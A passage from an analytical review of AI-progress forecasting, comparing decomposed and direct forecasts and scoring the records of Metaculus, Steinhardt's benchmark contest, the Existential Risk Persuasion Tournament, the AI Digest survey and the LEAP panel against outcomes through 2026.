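Economists can use the same two methods to forecast inflation. They can forecast the overall rate directly, or forecast the prices of components such as food, energy and housing and add them up using known weights. The statistical office defines the index as the weighted sum of its components, so forecasters can't overlook one, but neither method is always more accurate.

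Adding up forecasts of the components works well when the components behave differently. A jump in petrol prices may soon reverse, while a rise in rents may last for years. A direct model that uses only past values of total inflation makes the same forecast in both cases.

The direct method has the advantage when a weak influence affects every part of the total. Suppose the price changes of 100 equally weighted goods each combine a shared influence with a standard deviation of 0.3 and an independent one with a standard deviation of 1. The shared influence accounts for only 8% of the variance in any one price change, so an economist who models the goods separately may reasonably ignore it. But the independent influences mostly cancel when the price changes are averaged, and the shared influence then accounts for 90% of the variance. Combining 100 good models that ignore it can therefore produce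 a poor forecast of the total.

*Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate* (Hendry and Hubrich, 2011) proposes a third method, which forecasts the total directly but includes the components as variables in the model. Energy prices, for example, can help predict inflation without a separate energy forecast. Simulations and forecasts of US inflation before and after 1984 supported the method. However, each added component requires estimating another coefficient, and those estimates may be poor when data are limited. Hendry and Hubrich reduce this problem by selecting only some of the components or condensing them into a few variables.

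They also examined what happens if the economy's behavior changes just as someone makes a forecast. Such a shift affects how accurate the methods are but not which is more accurate. If the same holds for AI, a sudden change in the pace of progress would be no reason to prefer either a composite model or a direct estimate.

### Recent tests on forecasting questions

The early psychology experiments mostly asked about facts that someone could look up. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) used real forecasts in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*. They asked 96 members of the public in April 2019 for the probability that Theresa May would call an election within 30 days, that Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a marijuana-based drink, and that Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court competition. For each question, participants then estimated two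 parts separately, the chance that the action would succeed and the lowest chance of success at which the person named in the question would go ahead.

The researchers combined these parts in four ways. Under the simplest rule, people act whenever their chance of success exceeds their minimum. This rule produced only forecasts of 0%, 100%, or 50% for a tie, and they had worse Brier scores than the direct forecasts. The other three rules allowed for uncertainty and produced better scores than the direct forecasts. But about half of the combined forecasts scored worse than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%.

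Much of the improvement may have come from making the forecasts less extreme. One of the successful rules can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%. The three rules made the worst forecasters more accurate and the best less accurate, as you would expect if they mainly moved answers towards 50%. Moving each direct forecast part of the way to 50% might have worked just as well.

Thinking about the parts may help even without a formula. Participants could revise their direct forecasts after estimating the parts. They changed only 31% of their answers, but those improved by an average of 0.05 on the Brier score. People chose which answers to revise, so this doesn't show that everyone would gain as much.

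In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company FutureSearch used language models to split questions into parts. They sampled 500 questions about politics, economics and other events in late 2025, and an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions. Gemini 3 Pro then read these forecasts along with the research on the main question and gave a final probability. This resembles Hendry and Hubrich's method more than calculating an answer from its parts, because the model didn't have to combine the subforecasts by a set formula.

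The average Brier score improved from 0.141 without subquestions to 0.132 with them. When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of the resamples, so the evidence of a gain is fairly good but not conclusive. All of the gain came from better calibration, with calibration error falling from 0.026 to 0.008. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that did not.

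For the version with subquestions, the agents also did additional research, two days after researching the main questions. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of splitting from the effect of having more and newer information. A cleaner test would give the same additional research to a model that answers only the main question. Neither this experiment nor the one by Gomez and colleagues tested skilled human forecasters.

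### Application to AI dates

Some quantities in an AI forecast are well suited to splitting. The number of operations needed to train transformative AI is very large and unfamiliar, like the quantities for which splitting helped most. Forecasters can also look up some of the parts, such as the price of chips. Participants in the 1994 experiment had to guess even the US population, and in the immigration question their median guess was wrong by a factor of nearly two. With good data on the parts, splitting should do better than it did in the laboratory.

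Other parts may be no easier to estimate than the date itself. If experts' estimates of how much computing power AGI needs differ by many orders of magnitude, a model built on them could end up like the estimate of Argentine immigrants.

The list of parts is a harder problem. In the 1975 experiment, the researchers wrote the list and made sure simple arithmetic on the parts would give the answer. In a small side test, 11 students who split two problems themselves did worse on both than 11 others who were given a list, though the difference was not statistically significant.

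There is no agreed list of steps to transformative AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include cheap robots among their ten steps, but someone who considers automating office work and research transformative enough would leave robots out. Adding a line for "everything else" is unlikely to make up fully for omissions. The mechanics had such a line and long experience with cars that would not start, yet they moved less than half of the missing share to it. AI forecasters do not have comparable experience, since there are no past arrivals of transformative AI to learn from.

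## Tournaments and forecasting platforms, 2019 to 2025

Transformative AI has not arrived, but thousands of people have made narrow AI forecasts that have since resolved. The main records up to 2025 come from Metaculus, from a benchmark forecasting contest that began in 2021, and from a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity. Many of the forecasters had good track records or a chance to win money, but they still made large errors.

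### Metaculus questions on AI progress

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, numbers of new papers, and economic measures such as the market value of technology companies. Forecasters predicted outcomes between six months and more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 questions had resolved, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the pooled forecasts as they stood when each question closed.

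The average log score was low, at 0.70 compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions about quantities, and roughly three in ten forecasts scored worse than an even spread over the permitted range. Questions with more forecasters did not score better, but nearly all questions had at least 25 forecasters, and adding people beyond that may help little.

The table shows how errors in opposite directions made these forecasts look unbiased overall. If forecasts are unbiased, about a quarter of the results should show faster progress than the forecast's 75th percentile, and about a quarter slower progress than its 25th.

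| Type of question | Resolved | Faster than the 75th percentile | Slower than the 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 15 | 7 |
| Numbers of papers | 17 | 0 | 9 |
| Computing hardware | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Economic measures | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 69 | 15 | 23 |

Across all 69 questions, the expected number in each of the last two columns is about 17. The actual counts were 15 unexpectedly fast results and 23 unexpectedly slow ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. But all 15 of the fast results were benchmarks and most of the slow ones were not, so the balance depended on the mix of questions. If Open Philanthropy had commissioned more questions about benchmarks and fewer about papers, the same forecasters would have looked too cautious about AI.

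Many of the benchmark errors were small, but the forecasters were too confident. On COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, the middle half of the forecast distribution for June 2021 was only 57.3 to 57.6. Forecasters expected the record to stand for the four months after the question closed, but a new paper soon beat it, and the result was 58.7. The forecast missed by little more than a point and got a log score of −2.61.

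The worst errors on hardware were much larger. Forecasters overestimated by a factor of three how much performance a dollar would buy from the best graphics card in January 2022. Prieto blames high prices caused by shortages after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. An expert in AI research could have made the same mistake.

The 69 questions also provide less evidence than 69 independent questions would. Three were about the number of papers published on reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, in overlapping periods, and the forecasts were too high on all three. Another three were about computer vision papers, also in overlapping periods, and those forecasts were too high as well. A single slowdown in publishing could therefore account for several errors.

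Metaculus published a more favorable analysis of its record on 152 AI questions, some of them from the same series. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. The site's own weighted forecast, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records and moves the result away from 50%, scored 0.182. Both beat 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%.

Metaculus scored the other 88 questions, which asked for quantities, with the continuous ranked probability score. This is the forecast's average Brier score across yes-or-no questions at every possible threshold (will the value be below 10, below 11, and so on). The median forecast scored 0.096 and the weighted forecast 0.103, while an even spread over the permitted range scored 0.172. Weighting people by their past accuracy, together with the other adjustments, helped on yes-or-no questions but not on quantities.

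The choice of score explains much of the difference in tone between the two analyses. A confident forecast that narrowly misses gets a very poor log score, but the continuous ranked probability score penalizes it lightly. A Metaculus employee noted in the comments that the median forecast had been overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst. Most of the forecasts could easily have been close to the truth and still have given too narrow a range.

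Metaculus also simulated how much luck affects the Brier score. If the median forecast had been perfectly calibrated, it would still have scored worse than 0.207 on such a set nearly a quarter of the time. This is a good defense against the claim that its forecasts were near chance, but it also means 64 questions are too few to establish good calibration.

Both analyses use weak baselines. The score of an even spread depends on the range the question's writer chose, and a wide range makes the even spread easy to beat. Neither analysis tested whether forecasters beat "no change" or a simple trend.

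### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, organized a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Participants gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level. A third tests whether models can recognize actions in videos, and the fourth tests whether they can classify images altered to fool them.

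| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters considered even a score of 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. They had some reason to, since the best score had been 6.9%. The researchers who built the benchmark had also found that scores rose very slowly as models got larger, and they thought substantial progress would require better algorithms. Steinhardt, whose group had released MATH, had expected slower progress than the forecasters did.

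Google's Minerva model produced the 50.3% on the day the question resolved. Had the question resolved one day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The accuracy of a forecast for one date on one benchmark can therefore be mostly luck. But the date explains only part of the error, because the forecasters had originally expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and the best score was 69.6% by June 2023.

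Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The prizes were small, at about $20 per person for each question, Hypermind's software limited how wide some distributions could be, and perhaps the best forecasters had not taken part. However, Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record that used software without that limit. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt concluded that the progress really had been surprising.

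Some forecasters did better in the second year. In July 2022, Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023, and later compared them with the results in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The actual score on MATH fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the score on MMLU, 86.4%, fell at the 66th. The pooled forecast on Metaculus did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but again forecast far too low a score on MMLU. At one point their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing methods would have given about 74%.

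Two questions are too few to show that anyone had learned to forecast AI, but Steinhardt had also explained the MATH forecast by splitting the expected gain into parts. Better ways of choosing among a model's many answers could easily add 8 percentage points, more training on mathematics about 5, and better step-by-step prompting 3 to 5. The actual gain was about 18 points, and Steinhardt later estimated where it came from. Choosing among answers added nothing, because the system that used it had trained on data the rules did not allow. The winning model had less specialized mathematical training than Minerva, which probably lowered its score by a point. The largest contribution, about 8 points, probably came from training on step-by-step solutions, and another 2 came from more general training data, a factor Steinhardt had forgotten to include. The forecast of the total gain was more accurate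 than the breakdown because errors in the parts partly offset each other.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to estimate the chances of catastrophes from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other causes, and to forecast many shorter-term quantities. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, wrote down their reasoning and tried to persuade each other. The institute paid for both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

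Thirty-eight of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. They covered renewable energy, carbon capture and weapons as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
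| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Some superforecasters started from outdated information. In the first stage, their 95th percentile forecast for the MATH benchmark in 2024 was only 55%, although Minerva had just scored 50%. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better partly because they heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, but not by enough.

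The four results, which the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7%, were not independent, because general advances in language models helped with all of them. If they had been independent, they would be strong evidence that the superforecasters were too cautious. At the other extreme, they amount to a single surprise with a probability of about 10%, which even perfectly calibrated forecasters would experience one time in ten. The truth is probably in between. The earlier errors on Hypermind were in the same direction, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation.

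Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The median climate expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected $3.50 per kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

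Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants did not beat a forecast of no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but no evidence that it beat the trend forecast.

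The institute explains that the formulas did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Predicting no change is hard to beat on whether a country will use a nuclear weapon, but it was a terrible forecast for the MATH benchmark. The comparison shows that beating the public is a low standard, but it covers all subjects together, so it does not show that a formula would have beaten people on the AI questions.

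### Inputs, outcomes and the difficulty of narrow questions

The records do not show that forecasts of inputs are consistently more accurate than forecasts of outcomes. Inputs might seem easier to forecast because companies plan chip factories and data centers years ahead, while a benchmark score can jump with one paper.

On Metaculus, forecasters were too optimistic about hardware and too pessimistic about benchmarks. Lowering every input forecast and raising every benchmark forecast would not reliably correct for this, because XPT participants underestimated an important input, the cost of training. Superforecasters and experts both expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. In Metaculus' *Most expensive AI training run by year*, the first year to resolve already came in at $178 million, above the median forecast of about $128 million.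 A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post noticed that XPT experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion, so the discussion probably made their forecasts less accurate.

Graphics card prices and training-run budgets are both inputs, but card prices depend on factories and other buyers, while budgets depend on how much a few companies are willing to risk. A good record of forecasting one is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting the other. Errors in forecasting such inputs also affect composite models. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that using XPT superforecasters' answers as inputs to one well-known model moves its date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090.

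The MATH question had nearly every advantage that people claim for narrow questions. It was about a fixed test with a public record of past scores, the first deadline was less than a year away, and forecasters could win money. Their median forecast was still off by 38 percentage points. A clear resolution rule removes doubt about what counts as an answer, but the answer can still be hard to predict.

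Direct forecasts of AGI might be even less accurate than these narrow ones, but anyone who prefers narrow forecasts because they are reliable has to explain this record. One possible answer is that forecasters have improved. Epoch AI found that most median benchmark forecasts for 2025 in the AI Digest survey were fairly close to the actual results. Another possible answer is that some narrow questions are much easier than others, so accurate forecasts on the easy questions don't show that forecasts on the harder ones are reliable.

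### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The XPT also let the Forecasting Research Institute check whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%, according to Hadshar's write-up with the institute. If the most accurate near-term forecasters had clustered around one of these answers, that would have been some reason to favor it.

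The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Short-run skill could carry over to long-run forecasts despite this result. Testing that would require correlating accuracy on early questions with accuracy on later ones, whose outcomes are not yet known. The institute could only correlate early accuracy with people's answers to the later questions. If the true risk is close to the median estimate, skilled forecasters might answer near the median while unskilled ones err equally often above and below it. The average answer would then be the same at every level of skill, and the correlation would be zero even though skill carried over.

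The result shows that, in this group, giving more weight to people with better short-run scores would not have changed the combined estimate of long-run risk much. But it concerns the chance of a catastrophe, not the date of AGI, and someone may expect AGI soon and still think it will be safe.

A score over 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill. Suppose each event has a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Another says 40% or 60% at random, scoring 0.16 when lucky and 0.36 when not, for an expected score of 0.26. The worse forecaster beats the perfect one about 31% of the time over 38 questions and about 14% of the time over 100. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) reports, based on simulated tournaments, that 100 questions are too few to reliably reveal differences in long-term accuracy.

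This noise makes a real correlation look smaller. If luck accounted for 70% of the variation in scores (a made-up figure), a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear as 0.25 × √0.3, or about 0.14. With 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. The study could therefore have missed a modest relationship, though probably not a strong one.

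The short-run questions may also have been unsuited to settling the dispute. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts over the long range but not over the short range. If worried and unworried people expect the same events by 2025, those events cannot show which side is right. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that good short-run indicators of long-run outcomes were "elusive".

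A general expectation of fast progress could explain why AI experts were both less surprised than superforecasters on the AI questions and more worried about extinction. It would have raised their forecasts for MATH and, through an earlier date for powerful AI, their estimates of the risk this century. Being right about MATH doesn't settle whether powerful AI would be dangerous. The experts may also be an unusual group. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and suggested that those who stayed were more open to unorthodox ideas.

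Another possible test of reliability in the tournament was how well participants predicted each other's answers, which the institute rewarded on questions about dates after 2030. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters did better on this test only because they were better at predicting each other. They are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so their success may reflect familiarity with one another rather than insight into the future.

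*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends more tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, but treats how to use the resulting track records for long-range questions as an open problem. The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

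## Panels and surveys forecasting 2025 and 2026

The remaining XPT questions about AI will take years to resolve, but AI Digest's survey of volunteers and the LEAP panel, both newer, ask mainly about the next year or two. LEAP's members have also forecast a date for AGI.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest found most of its 421 respondents through X and its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Epoch AI thinks the respondents probably expected more near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world, so their results are weak evidence of how well the public or a typical AI researcher would have done.

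The last column of the table shows the median respondent's expected rise divided by the actual rise. A value of 1 means the forecast was exact, and a value below 1 means the quantity rose more than expected.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Expected rise ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
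| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |

RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and Cybench uses problems from professional hacking competitions.

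The two nearly exact forecasts are a little less impressive than they look. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The AI Futures Project counts 138 people who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it, so two-thirds of respondents had to foresee a rise of 17 points rather than 39. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low.

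On Cybench, some respondents argued that the tasks were hard but didn't extrapolate from the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents reasoned that companies optimize their models for the test and that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is puzzled that the score stopped near 80%.

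The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, about equally because the survey's starting figure was too low and because respondents expected too little growth. The starting figure was $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. Respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, but it grew 4.8-fold, which is 1.4 times as much. A less important problem is that some people may have forecast the whole year's revenue when the question asked for annualized revenue, which is the latest month's multiplied by 12. That mistake wouldn't have changed the answer of anyone who multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate.

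Respondents also forecast OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three rose, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question can't be scored. The median respondent also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

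Epoch AI suggests that people forecast these real-world effects less well partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. This explanation fits the revenue question but not the public concern question, for which the pollster Gallup publishes a monthly figure. These effects also depend on factors that have little to do with a model's ability, such as what OpenAI chooses to rate and what else voters are worried about.

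The contrast between revenue and benchmark forecasts also depends on the scale used to measure error. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far a forecast can fall short, while revenue has no such ceiling. On Cybench, the median forecast implied that 38% of the tasks would remain unsolved, but only 18% did. Measured this way, the forecast was off by a factor of 2.1, slightly more than the revenue forecast.

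Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, covers a longer period and shows a similar pattern. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) found that its technical forecasts were mostly right, unlike most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones. Nardo argues that a good record of forecasting capabilities is becoming less useful because politics and the economy increasingly shape how AI will go.

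### Early and late HLMI dates in the survey

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest. Their forecasts scored only slightly worse, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Progress was faster than the median forecast on Cybench and OSWorld but slower on SWE-bench Verified. High forecasts therefore did well on some questions and badly on others, which partly explains the tie. Three members of the AI Futures Project who shared their names ranked 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. They did particularly well on Cybench and worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where their forecasts were too high. Forecasters who did badly may have been less willing to share their names, so these ranks don't show how people who expect AGI early generally performed.

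The survey was also a weak test of late dates. Since 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, few could have expected it as late as 2060. Only ten questions resolved, half of them about benchmarks whose scores tend to rise together. The survey could easily have missed a real difference in skill between the groups.

AI Digest's 2026 survey, which closed in January 2026, again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. Its questions resolve at the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, published her own forecasts for the same date on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She forecast $110 billion in annualized revenue for the three companies, with an 80th percentile of $300 billion. She also forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of about 15 to 40 hours.

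By March, Cotra thought the second forecast was much too low, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains. METR had just estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. If the two sets of tasks are comparable, Cotra's January forecast was only slightly low, and the March judgment was premature.

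### LEAP's forecasts of benchmarks and revenue

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to continue it through 2028. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The experts' professions make little difference to their forecasts. When the institute compared the professions in pairs on each question, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

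The panel greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath. In the early surveys that Murphy and colleagues analyzed, only 23% of experts expected AI to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030. Todd, a panel member, forecast a best score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most. The best score had already passed that by the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was 94%. More than six months before Todd answered, AI Digest's volunteers had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. On this question, the volunteers' general expectation of fast progress helped more than the panel's better credentials and later information.

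The next large miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in late 2025 expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

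A commenter on the institute's post noted that this score meant solving five problems out of 15. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three between them. The question counts the best score by any model, so luck pushes the result upwards. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average has a 16% chance of solving at least five of 15, and developers test many models. But luck can't explain the score of 53% that Todd reports for the end of 2025. That is equivalent to eight problems of 15, and a model that averages 20% would solve that many less than 1% of the time.

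In the survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of the year, the median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already close to the expert and superforecaster medians and slightly above the public's.

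Kinniment and colleagues found in November that 50% time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% time horizon grows at that rate from May to the end of the year, it will reach about 14 hours, four times the median expert's forecast. This estimate is rough because METR changed its tasks and the 80% time horizon may grow at a different rate from the 50% one.

The panel's longer-range forecast looks even more cautious. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling time of about seven months. But the median expert did not expect 8 hours until 2030, which implies a doubling time of two and a half to three years after December. The medians may come from different people, so perhaps no single expert expected this slowdown, but METR's data showed no sign of one. Superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028 and the public by 2037.

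The same tendency appears outside benchmarks. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but that the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

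### Todd's scoring of recent forecasters

In an October 2026 review, Todd concludes that nearly everyone underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. He considers superforecasters and the public the most mistaken, experts somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies slightly too optimistic. When company heads said something would happen in six months, he writes, it usually took six to 18 months.

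He openly acknowledges his errors, including giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. Of his five LEAP forecasts, he counts three as within his stated intervals and two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, as much too low. But only one of those three, on AI-assisted work, can be checked against a known result, the 5.7% at the end of 2025. The other two, on the time horizon and revenue at the end of 2026, had not resolved in October, and he thought he might have been too optimistic about revenue.

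This early scoring favors his conclusion. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast for December can prove too low in July but can't prove too high until the deadline. A reviewer who scores forecasts halfway through the year will find underestimates and no overestimates, even if the forecasts are unbiased. Cotra's early verdict has the same problem. The misses on FrontierMath were far too large for early scoring to explain, but testing the claim about "almost everyone" requires a count after all the questions have resolved.

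His choice of questions also matters, because he concentrates on benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, where progress was fast. He mentions only briefly that he and most others correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment. He doesn't discuss AI Digest's questions on SWE-bench Verified and public concern, where the median forecast was too high. His rule of thumb for company leaders can't be tested properly either, because many of their statements have no rule for judging whether they came true. For example, Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, and anyone scoring that statement first has to decide what it means.

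A forecaster could predict METR's results perfectly and still greatly overestimate how much work AI can do unsupervised. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those in real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's trend. Revenue is evidence against such an overestimate, since customers presumably pay for usefulness. By Todd's figures, the largest AI company had revenue of about $65 billion a year in September 2026, while even *AI 2027*, whose scenario mostly predicted faster progress than occurred, predicted $38 billion.

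### Misses with a common cause

Several of these misses came from one judgment, that the faster progress since 2024 might not last. Todd assumed a rate between the old one and the new one, which made his benchmark forecasts too low, and Cotra made a similar compromise in January 2026. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a 50% time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised the forecast only to 24 hours because it was unclear whether the trend had steepened. These choices are reasonable under uncertainty, but a forecaster who makes the same choice on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons will be wrong on all three together. The three misses are therefore little more than one independent piece of evidence that the forecaster is too cautious.

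Some respondents also erred on both Cybench and the ratings of biological and chemical risk because they expected companies to understate dangerous abilities. They misjudged companies' incentives, not the speed of AI progress, so this error was not a reason to raise every forecast.

Revenue forecasts should probably be considered separately from benchmark forecasts. Cotra's 2025 forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast a week before o3 was announced, but her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low. Todd was too low on benchmarks and possibly too high on revenue. If one belief about the pace of AI drove both kinds of forecast, their errors would normally go in the same direction. An outdated starting figure accounts for about half of the 2025 revenue error and doesn't affect the benchmark forecasts.

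Uncertainty about the new trend is a weaker excuse for LEAP's later misses, because the faster trend had by then continued for more than a year. Todd says he had corrected his mistake by the end of 2025, but the panel's median forecasts were still too low on LiveCodeBench Pro that December and on time horizons the following spring. Errors in the same direction in three separate surveys suggest that the panel as a whole was slow to learn from its misses.

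### LEAP's date for AGI

In the spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050, and both groups gave an 80% chance that it arrives this century. Assuming it does arrive this century, experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters had expected slower progress than AI experts did in the XPT, but they now expected both AGI and the 8-hour time horizon slightly sooner than LEAP's experts did.

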